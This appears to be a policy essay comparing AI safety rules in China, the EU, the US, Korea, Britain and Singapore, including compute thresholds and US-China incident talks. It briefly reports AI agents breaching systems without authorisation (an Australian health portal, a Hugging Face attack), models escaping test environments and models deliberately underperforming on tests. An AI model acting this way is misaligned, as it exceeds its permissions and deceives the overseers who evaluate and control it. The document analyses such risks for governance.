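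Some descriptions of version 3.0 overstate what is new in it. CNR's report praised it for widening the view from single technical steps to the entire process, but a year earlier Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, wrote in China Daily that version 2.0 had moved from a static list of risks to governing AI over its full life cycle. The clearer novelty of 3.0 is its separate sections on agents and on embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that AI controls. Wen explains that what agents do in virtual space can now spill over into the physical world, which happened much less when people mainly used software to record and share information. Version 3.0 also has boxes describing actual incidents, and the longer guidance on managing agents.

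### Ideology and export controls as safety risks

OhmyNews finds that the Framework covers the catastrophes that worry American legislators, along with other risks that are missing from American texts. These include illegal information that threatens the state's ideological security, "cognitive warfare" (influencing how a population thinks) and information cocoons (the habit of seeing only what one already agrees with). The Framework also covers the loss of cultural diversity, unequal access to AI and the strain on carbon targets. In OhmyNews's summary, Americans worry that technology will escape human control, while the Chinese authorities worry about it escaping the order of state and society.

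The contrast with Europe is weaker. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess four risks, including manipulation of large populations, and its drafters suggested that companies also consider environmental damage. But signatories look for threats to people and to democratic processes, while China's concept of ideological security protects the ruling party's doctrine, which a chatbot could endanger by accurately describing a censored event.

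The Framework's inherent risks include a more unusual entry on the supply chain. It states that "certain countries" use technological monopolies and export controls to block the global AI supply chain, which could cut off chips, software, tools and services. Similar wording has been in the Framework since version 1.0. A shortage can make systems less safe, for instance if a hospital's AI service stops receiving security updates, but the Framework puts the policy of foreign governments in the same class as biased training data. Under TC260's classification, the American rule of November 2026 against renting restricted chips to Chinese developers, which Washington regards as a security measure, adds to a safety risk.

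The principles for trustworthy AI in Appendix 3 are similarly political. OhmyNews reports that they include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. These are positions from Chinese diplomacy, and they suggest that TC260 wrote the document, half of which is in English, partly for foreign governments. Geopolitechs' newsletter article *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that the CAC hoped version 2.0 would advance cooperation on AI safety through multilateral bodies.

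Tse told Reuters, in remarks that Outlook India repeats, that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and prioritize them differently.

### The official case

The day after the release, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered questions about American researchers' warnings that AI could kill everyone. He said China gives equal weight to development and security, and keeps improving its laws, policies and ethical rules so that AI stays "safe, reliable and controllable". He described the measures in the new Framework as recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He added that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should play the main part.

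Officials and their advisers defend the non-binding form mainly for its speed. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to write the text, told CCTV that the government "runs alongside" the technology. Li said the guidance changes as the models do, and the sandboxes give companies room to make and correct mistakes. A committee that revises its guidance every September can respond to a development such as agents within a year, whereas the EU's legislators needed an amending law to change a few dates.

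Wen argues that companies have reasons to follow the Framework even though it is not binding. He calls it a yardstick that regulators can use when supervising companies, and he expects customers to trust a business more if it meets the recommendations. On the 华侨网 page he also rejects the idea that safety comes at the expense of innovation. He thinks the authorities should tighten safeguards when they find a higher risk and relax them when they find a lower one, and that an innovation that causes great damage was never really effective.

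Much of this argument is persuasive for ordinary products. The regulator that guides the Framework also decides which chatbots can reach the public, so a Chinese company has more reason to follow its advice than an American company has to follow the AI Risk Management Framework. It is weaker for dangers that arise before a product exists, when a company has no customers to reassure and nothing to register.

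### Catastrophic risk, enforcement and content control

No binding Chinese rule in force requires developers to assess whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape human control. The Framework mentions catastrophic risks at the start of its principles, but only to recommend that people "actively study" guidelines that everyone could agree on. Large developers in California must at least publish how they assess such risks, and signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must test for them.

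This may be partly because influential advisers did not think the matter urgent. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted in a late 2025 report that artificial general intelligence could escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely to happen soon.

Officials' tone has since changed. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that break out of test environments. A September issue of AI Safety in China reported that the regulator had raised loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks. The planned standard for agents would write some of these concerns into law.

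Companies have also begun to act by themselves. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, published a policy on systemic risk in December 2026, which ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* summarises. It sorts the company's models into three levels:

- A model weaker than the best open-weight model in the world may go online, and DeepSeek may publish its weights.
- A model that equals or beats the best open-weight model, but is behind the global frontier, needs an analysis against the company's red lines, strict safeguards and explicit approval. Before publishing the weights, the company must also test the model without its guardrails.
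- For a model at or beyond the global frontier, DeepSeek must keep the weights private unless it can show an adequate margin between the remaining risk and its red lines.

The policy goes further than any binding Chinese rule, which is notable because DeepSeek built its reputation on free models. But the levels depend on what competitors have released, not directly on what a model can do. If another company published the weights of a model that could help build a weapon, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would drop to the lowest level, even though it might be dangerous itself. The policy is also voluntary, and DeepSeek can rewrite it.

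It is unclear how the Framework would be enforced, because it sets no penalties and makes no official responsible for applying it. If regulators use it to judge companies, as Wen suggests, a company may suffer for departing from a text it was free to ignore. The EU's Code of Practice raises a similar problem, but the AI Act lists the duties and possible fines, and a company can ask a court to interpret them. Wen presents this use of the Framework as an advantage. It helps regulators, who can press a company without proving that it broke a rule, and some companies may prefer informal pressure to a published fine.

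Li describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. But Wang Zhiwei told CCTV, in the report on CNR's site, that China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails. He also wanted better coordination on risks that span AI, data security and personal information. Wang is a division head at the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, which helped write the Framework.

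Critics can also argue that the Chinese system puts control of content first. The 2023 measures protect the state's values, and the rules of 2025 and 2026 cover image labelling and artificial companions. A developer with a limited safety budget will spend it on the problems for which the regulator can close its service, so the model's political output will come before its laboratory capabilities. The Framework covers both ideological security and human survival, but only ideological security already has binding rules.

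Defenders can reply that the authorities had to build registration, testing and standards for some purpose, and can now use them to address other risks. The work on agents supports this argument, since TC260 applied its experience with chatbots to a danger that has little to do with content. Protecting children from manipulative software is also a safety aim that many Western governments share.

But China's regulatory process has made little progress on the other risks so far. The think tank that gave loss of control a low priority also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

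## Other governments and the first steps towards common rules

Few governments outside the United States and China have a domestic frontier developer to regulate, but South Korea, Britain and Singapore have still built systems for governing AI. South Korea's starts from where people use AI, Britain's from the results of model tests, and Singapore's from how companies run agents. Since September 2026 governments have also begun to discuss rules that would apply across borders, though nothing they have agreed so far is binding.

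### South Korea, Britain and Singapore

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, regulates mainly by area of use. It lists ten "high-impact" areas, including energy, health care, nuclear power, hiring, lending, transport and education. A company that offers AI in one of them must manage the AI's risks, keep people in charge of it and, as far as is technically possible, explain its results. The company judges for itself whether its product counts as high-impact, and can ask the science ministry to confirm. OhmyNews reports that the ministry has received only ten or so such requests, and that it aims to finish revising its guidelines by January 2027. The Act also sets safety duties for models above a compute threshold.

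A law of this kind covers harms that rules on frontier models don't, such as a modest model wrongly turning down a loan applicant, but it fits agents less well. OhmyNews argues that a law drawn around areas of use cannot regulate AI that moves between them, and points out that Korea has no national system for agents' identities, permissions and retirement. The attack on Hugging Face supports this criticism, because the agents were taking a test at the time and none of the ten areas would obviously have applied.

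Britain has no frontier AI law. In July 2024 the government promised requirements for the developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by late 2026. The government relies on the AI Security Institute, a body within the science ministry that tests frontier models, often before release, and studies how agents behave when they could exceed their instructions. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025, when it put more weight on crime and national security. Developers give the institute access voluntarily, and it cannot demand a model, delay a release or fine anyone.

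The British approach is fast because the institute can start testing for a new danger without waiting for Parliament. Developers also have a reason to cooperate, because the testers can draw on the knowledge of the security services. But a company can withdraw if the results are inconvenient, and the institute could do little except object.

Singapore mostly issues guidance. In January 2026 the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates telecoms and media, published a voluntary framework for organisations that deploy AI agents. It advises them to assess the risks and limit what an agent can reach before deploying it, decide who is accountable for it, add technical controls, and teach users what it can and cannot do. Organisations must still follow Singapore's ordinary laws, such as those on personal data.

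Singapore also uses its good relations with both Washington and Beijing to bring researchers together. In May 2026 it hosted a meeting that led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. People from the EU's AI Office and the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes also took part, but nobody from CAISI, the American testing body, is listed.

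The contributors agreed on ten principles for managing agents. For example, an agent should have only the access its task requires, investigators should be able to trace its actions to an identity, and people should be able to interrupt it. Chinese officials could accept much of this, since the agent controls in China's latest Framework also start with identity and minimal permissions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity and that those for groups of interacting agents are still being researched. This gap is awkward because hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face attack. The contributors call the document a scientific consensus, "not a policy document", so it does not oblige any government to change its laws. They also argue that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, which suggests that developers' incentives are a larger obstacle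 than missing research.

### A Call for Control

In November 2023 the United States, China and 26 other countries, along with the EU, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The next large statement asked for more and had neither superpower behind it. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. The official text is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories refer to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and entered real systems without authorisation, and they make three requests:

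- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
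- UN member states should build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The official list has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, whose president, Ursula von der Leyen, signed. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland (whose president and prime minister both signed), Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Some press accounts differ slightly. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* describes Singapore as the only Asian country involved, overlooking Kazakhstan, Bahrain and the Emirates. It also lists the EU itself, although leaders of only eight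 of the 27 member states had signed.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent, as The Jakarta Post noted, and so was South Korea. The statement remains open to other leaders. France has since backed a separate initiative, President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it in November and promised to have mechanisms for shutting their systems down. The French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

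The Call for Control is not binding either. The testing it requests from companies becomes mandatory only if a legislature requires it, and the signatories did not promise to pass such laws. The request would change little in the EU, where the AI Act already requires evaluation and the Code of Practice normally requires outside evaluators. Canada, Australia or Singapore would need new legislation to make the testing compulsory, and they would have less leverage than the EU over foreign developers because their markets are much smaller.

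Sharing incident reports is a more modest aim and probably easier to achieve. A government would first have to require companies to report to it, and then agree with other governments on what to pass on. Australia has a direct interest in this because, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal there. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave the general reason for signing when he said that the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards "will require international cooperation".

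### Which threshold would bring states together

The proposal for a UN institution is the most ambitious part of the Call and the least developed. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement does not establish an agency, specify the thresholds or create a global testing regime. Governments would have to negotiate all of these. The signatories did not ask for a slowdown in AI development.

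The choice of threshold would largely determine what the institution could do. Training compute is easy to count, and officials could know the figure before a model exists, but two models trained with the same compute can have very different abilities. A threshold based on tests, such as whether a model can carry out a major cyberattack alone, would correspond more closely to the danger. It would also be harder to apply, because models can deliberately underperform during tests. States would need to replace the levels that companies now set with a single scale. They would also need evaluators with enough access to the models to apply it.

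A threshold that applied only to released models would also miss internal deployment. The signatories did not specify what the convened states could do. They might only exchange information, or they might recommend safeguards or demand a halt. A government could well accept exchanging information but refuse to let the convened states demand a halt.

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the Call and supported exploring such an institution. The UN already has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which could help define thresholds but has no power to inspect companies. Any verification would need the consent of the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's position is less clear.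 Its foreign ministry wants the UN to play the main role, but its leaders did not sign a statement asking for much the same thing.

### Washington and Beijing start to talk

After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China announced on 25 and 26 September that they had agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council calling them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Americans expected the next exchange "by November" and the Chinese "in November".

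The talks grew out of trade negotiations. On 20 September the two countries' economic teams discussed AI in exchanges that the Chinese side called candid, in-depth and constructive, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, describes this as the first session of the dialogue, led by Chinese vice premier He Lifeng and US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent. It reports that preparations for the next session went through the same trade framework. This arrangement gives the dialogue senior sponsors who already meet often, but it may also expose the talks to future disputes over tariffs or chips.

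In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about their differences. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should go ahead on AI's decision alone.

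VOA points out that no written statement from the meeting contains this agreement. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report by Volný, says the Chinese foreign ministry stated that both countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but did not mention limits on military systems. It is also unclear how much human involvement would be enough, for example whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed more narrowly that people, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

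On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as due that month, and 聯合新聞網 gave the date as 27 November. Neither government seems to have published an account of the session by early December. Trump and Xi were due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 later in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the incident channel still needs

A channel between Washington and Beijing could help if an American company's agents broke into Chinese infrastructure, because Beijing might take the intrusion for a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes him and Stephen Wu, an investor, who asked whether the text defines an incident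 and "who sits at each end". The governments' published wording includes neither detail.

Experts who spoke to VOA suggested several definitions. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson separates accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Triolo's trigger would have covered an intrusion like the one in Australia, but Chan's might not have.

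Triolo also said the channel would require each government to make large AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. The dialogue could change national law most directly through this domestic reporting requirement. In the United States, the duties to report frontier AI incidents come from the states, and California's emergency office may pass its reports to the federal government but does not have to. The channel therefore gives members of Congress a new argument for a federal reporting duty. Without one, the federal government would depend on companies to report voluntarily, or would learn of an incident from the victim.

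*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, goes further on the agenda. It calls for the two sides to agree on what counts as a major risk or a severe loss of control. It also calls for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if a country does not comply, and it would include more countries in the discussion. The commentary quotes Jerry McNerney, the Californian state senator, who suggested that his state could move first because federal cooperation might be slow. California could exchange testing methods with Chinese experts, but the US Constitution bars states from making treaties.

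Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than definitions. A government that reports an escaped model reveals something about what the model can do, and perhaps which of the government's systems were vulnerable. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasts depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship allows. He still saw value in the talks as a way to build confidence and understand the risks. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

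The US and Chinese armed forces already hold regular talks on avoiding unsafe encounters and on crisis communication, and both groups met in November. Unsafe encounters such as near-collisions between ships are much easier to define than AI incidents. Even so, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), the two countries' memorandum on preventing accidents has progressed slowly because of differing views within the US administration.

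## Which models the rules cover

Governments need to know which models they are talking about before they can share incident reports or agree on common tests, but their rules define the covered models differently. The EU, three American states and South Korea start with the amount of computation used to train a model, while China's guidance starts with how people use the system.

| Rule | Status | Training compute | Other criteria |
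|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Above 10^23 FLOP, a model usually counts as general-purpose; above 10^25, the Act presumes systemic risk | The Commission can designate models below 10^25 |
| California SB 53 | Binding | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the full duties |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the full duties |
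| Illinois SB 315 | Binding, mostly from 1 January 2027 | Definition close to California's | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Binding | 10^26 FLOP for the safety duties | Ten "high-impact" areas of use, whatever the compute |
| China's Framework 3.0 | Recommended | None | Where people use the system, how intelligent it is, how widely it has spread |
| China's draft standard on AI applications | Draft, likely to be recommended | None | Setting, task and capability; likelihood and severity of harm |

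The lower European threshold is roughly the compute that developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The threshold is only an indication, so a model that used 10^24 FLOP in training but can only transcribe speech is not a general-purpose model.

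The Act reserves its strictest duties for models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones, and presumes that any model above the higher line, 10^25, has such abilities. A provider can contest this when it notifies the European Commission, for instance with benchmark results, but it bears the burden of proof and owes the full duties while the Commission decides. The provider cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission considers that such a model still poses the risks the safeguards are meant to reduce.

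The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. A provider that disagrees with a designation must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

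California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has no such flexibility. It covers every general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of its capabilities, and officials cannot add a dangerous model that falls below that threshold.

Under TC260's draft standard on AI applications, released on 15 July 2026, a developer or operator identifies risks from the sector, the task (such as writing content, supporting a decision or controlling a machine) and the system's capability and autonomy. It then grades the application by how likely and how severe harm would be, without calculating compute. China Briefing reports that TC260 will take comments until September 2027. Whether a company has binding duties today still depends on whether it offers its service to the public, not on the draft or the Framework.

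### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, each chip's peak operations per second, the share of that peak the chips achieve, and the training time in seconds. That share is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another.

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, which is close to the figure the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100, and the company achieves 35% of that:

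10,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP

The model crossed the European threshold on the 34th day of training but is well under the Californian one, which would take about eleven months to reach on the same chips. With 100,000 chips, the total would be 2.7 × 10^26 operations, and the model would pass both.

The Commission also accepts a compute count based on the model itself. For many large language models, training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). Each parameter takes roughly two operations when the model processes a token and four when the training corrects the model. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade article, reports that the Austrian regulator RTR put Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 405B at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The formula gives that figure for a model with 405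 billion parameters if it was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens.

Deciding what to include is harder than the multiplication. The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This takes in:

- pre-training, fine-tuning and any other computation that directly changes the model's parameters;
- the generation of private synthetic data, including rejected samples, so a company that generates 100 samples and keeps 10 counts all 100;
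- the training of other models whose parameters the developer merged into this one.

Providers can leave out:

- tests that do not improve the model;
- the generation of synthetic data that anyone can access;
- the training of a larger model whose outputs taught this one;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers;
- research that improved the model only through "lessons learnt by humans".

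SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It does not mention synthetic data or merged models, so the same model can have different compute totals under the EU and California rules.

In the EU, a provider has to estimate a model's training compute before the large pre-training run starts, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed 10^25 FLOP. The estimate may be off by up to 30%, so a company that forecasts 8 × 10^24 FLOP could end up slightly over the threshold, and it has to keep checking during training. SB 53 also applies before training is finished if the developer intends to use enough compute.

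### Hard cases

Much of a model's ability can now come from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training reinforces what worked. Suppose a company uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 8 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. Neither stage passes the European threshold alone, but the total of 1.4 × 10^25 does. The Commission counts the second stage even if it happens after release, because it considers the model's life to continue past that point. California also adds the stages together. Neither the Commission nor California counts the computation that a finished model uses to answer a question, although a model that reasons for longer can often solve harder problems.

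Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, leaves a bigger gap. A company might train a large model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, use 10^24 to have it write training text, and use 2 × 10^24 to train a small model on that text. The Commission would count 3 × 10^24 for the small model, far below the threshold, even if the small model can do much of what the large one can. There is a sensible reason to leave out the large model's training, since counting it would bring in tiny models that run on a phone. The Commission could still designate the small model. SB 53 does not mention distillation, and it would be hard to count the large model's training as part of the small one's "original training run". China's draft standard handles this case better on paper, because the company would have to grade the small model by what it can do and where people use it.

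The Commission generally treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. The company then takes on the full duties if the original model had systemic risk. For Llama 3 405B, a third would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of 10^25 instead. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were that large. Removing an open-weight model's safety training takes far less compute, so the person who does it would normally fall outside the rule. The one-third test is only an indication, however, and the Commission could still treat that person as a provider if the change significantly affected the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In California, a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself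 used enough computing power to pass the threshold, so a start-up that lightly fine-tunes a giant open model is probably not covered.

A developer can also try to avoid the European rules by clearly excluding the EU when it supplies a model to others. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. That company would have to fulfil a provider's duties for a model it did not train, possibly without the information it needs to do so.

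Because of the revenue test, a developer's duties under SB 53 do not necessarily match how dangerous its model is. A company with revenue of $100 billion whose largest model used 5 × 10^25 FLOP has no duties under the law. A start-up with revenue of $50 million and a model of 3 × 10^26 FLOP has only the lighter duties. The same would be true of a laboratory with a model of that size that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing. The EU would presume that the models of all three pose systemic risk, because the Act sets no minimum revenue for that presumption.

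Because SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, a large company cannot avoid the rules for large developers by moving its models into a subsidiary. An investor that does not control the developer is not an affiliate, and its revenue is not counted. Only the previous calendar year's revenue counts, so a company that first passes $500 million in February does not become a large developer until the following January. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require another law.

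The phrase "lessons learnt by humans" causes a problem when AI does most of the work of building a successor model. If researchers run a hundred small experiments and use the results to design a better training run, the compute for the experiments does not count. If AI agents run the experiments, interpret them and design the run, the exclusion no longer fits, and the Commission's general rule seems to count the compute for the experiments and perhaps the compute the agents themselves used. The wording probably was not meant to settle this. The rule would also be difficult to apply, since a company with thousands of agents would have to separate the work that improved one model from everything else they did. This would matter mostly for smaller companies near the 10^25 threshold, because the leading developers already pass it in their main training runs.

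The greater difficulty is that AI research could make training more efficient. If agents found methods that needed a fifth of the compute, a successor could match the 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP model in the example above with 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP. A new pre-training run begins a new model, so the predecessor's compute would not count toward the successor's total, and the successor would fall below the European threshold. The company would still be the developer in either jurisdiction, even if an agent had started the run. Whether the duties apply to a successor used only inside the company depends on how each law treats internal use.

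### Is compute a good test?

The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" but considers it the most suitable test for now. The figure is available before a model exists and combines the model's size and the amount of its training data in one number. The test also mostly spares companies that cannot afford training runs of this size.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider similar points when it recommends changes to the definitions: whether developers can tell in advance that the law applies to them, how complicated the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold is fairly simple and developers can check it in advance, but it is harder for outsiders to verify. Developers of closed models do not usually publish their compute totals, so outsiders have to estimate them.

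The main objection to compute thresholds is that developers keep learning to do more with the same compute. In 2024 Epoch AI researchers estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language model performance had been halving about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. At the eight-month rate, performance that needed 10^25 FLOP would need only about 4 × 10^23 three years later.

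Of two models released in 2024, the Act presumes systemic risk for Llama 3 405B but not for DeepSeek's V3, although V3 did as well or better on most of the tests that DeepSeek chose and published. V3 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Training Llama 3 405B took more than ten times as much. Both models are now far behind the frontier, but the efficiency gains that produced V3 have continued.

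Over time, a fixed threshold also covers more models that are no longer exceptional. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that the European threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, was among the experts who supported revising the threshold and giving companies a way to rebut the presumption.

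The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, without a new statute. Raising it to 10^26 would match California's threshold and remove the presumption from models like Llama 3 405B. The higher threshold would still miss efficient models like V3, and more of them would be covered only if the Commission designated them.

The EU's definition of "the most advanced models" shifts as models improve. If a model released in 2027 were as good at hacking as the best models of 2025, its provider could argue that it is no longer among the most advanced. DeepSeek's release policy has a similar weakness because it ranks models against competitors. Supporters of a moving standard can reply that an attacker gains little from a model when better ones are already available, and that security teams have had time to prepare. This argument is reasonable for hacking, where defenders can repair software,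 but weaker for biological weapons.

Officials could test abilities directly, as President Trump's June 2026 order does for hacking, if they could deal with models that underperform on purpose. The Commission has said it may use benchmarks. But according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, a LexisNexis summary of an internal note, it made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year and put off work on the criteria for systemic risk. The threshold may therefore change well before a test of abilities replaces it.

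China's 2025 standard for generative AI services covers 31 kinds of risk and includes numerical evaluation thresholds. Zhang and colleagues argue that these thresholds show regulators there are willing to set standards based on capability. Most of the risks concern content and service quality, so the standard is more a precedent for using numerical thresholds than for regulating the dangers of frontier AI.

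Grading a system by its use has the advantage of taking into account where it could do harm. But the grade depends on judgements by the company that wants to sell the system, and China Briefing already advises companies to design products around a target tier. This is useful if it persuades a hospital's supplier to keep a doctor in charge of each decision, but less useful if the supplier only describes the same product more modestly.

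## What the rules in force say about self-improving AI

No law in force in the European Union, the United States or China limits how much of its research a developer may hand over to AI. Several official texts mention self-improvement, usually in a sentence or less. Some require companies to assess the risk, some require them to report their findings, and others only warn about it.

### Europe's recital, definition and list

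Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act lists models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" among its examples of systemic risk. Recitals explain the legislators' aims and create no duties by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce such risks, so a company that never considered whether its model could train others would find the omission hard to defend.

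The Code of Practice is more specific. It defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", wording that METR copied into its template for developers. Its list of possible sources of that risk includes deception, power-seeking, "self-improvement" and "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems". Loss of control is one of the four risks that every signatory with a model that poses systemic risk must assess.

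How early the duty applies depends on how one reads its wording. The last phrase seems to apply only at the top of Epoch's scale, because a model that leads projects while people check its work is not creating models "autonomously". "Self-improvement" could mean anything from a model that rewrites its own training code to one that helps an engineer do so. The drafters' separate list of capabilities for companies to consider is clearer, because it lists automating AI research and development separately and doesn't require the model to work alone. A signatory whose agents already do much of its research therefore can't wait for full autonomy to consider the question.

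METR's template shows what such an assessment might involve. It proposes a risk tier for AI research, which a model reaches if it succeeds half the time at realistic machine-learning projects that take experts eight hours or more, or if it makes researchers work more than twice as fast. Before developing such a model, a company would protect it against most thieves and tell governments, safety organisations and the public about the model's research abilities, even if it planned to use the model only internally. Before using it internally, the company would log and supervise the model's changes to code and data. It would also write a safety case, a structured argument that the model will not sabotage the company or set off an unsafe acceleration, and get approval from a governance board and an outside organisation.

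A company could meet one half of this test and not the other. OpenAI's agents, working alone, finished 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, which suggests they would fail the eight-hour test. But a company with such agents could easily have researchers who work at double speed. METR offers the tier only as an example, and the Code lets signatories set a more lenient one.

The Code's rule on forecasts may matter more in practice. If a signatory has defined a tier for AI research that it has not yet reached, officials in Brussels should have the signatory's estimate of when it will reach that tier. The public would see at most a summary.

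### What the state laws reach

California's SB 53 does not mention self-improvement or automated research. Its definition of catastrophic risk does include what happens inside a company, since it covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. The risk must still involve a single incident with casualties or damage above the law's limits. Of the listed causes, the most relevant to self-improving AI is a model that evades its developer's control.

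A model that doubles the speed of research while following instructions does not fit this definition, even if its makers worry about where the research leads. The law could still cover it indirectly. The incident has to involve "a" frontier model, which could arguably be a successor. If a company uses one model to build another, and foresees a material risk that the second will escape and cause a disaster, its use of the first model would contribute to the harm. I know of no court or official that has adopted this reading, and a company's lawyers would probably resist it.

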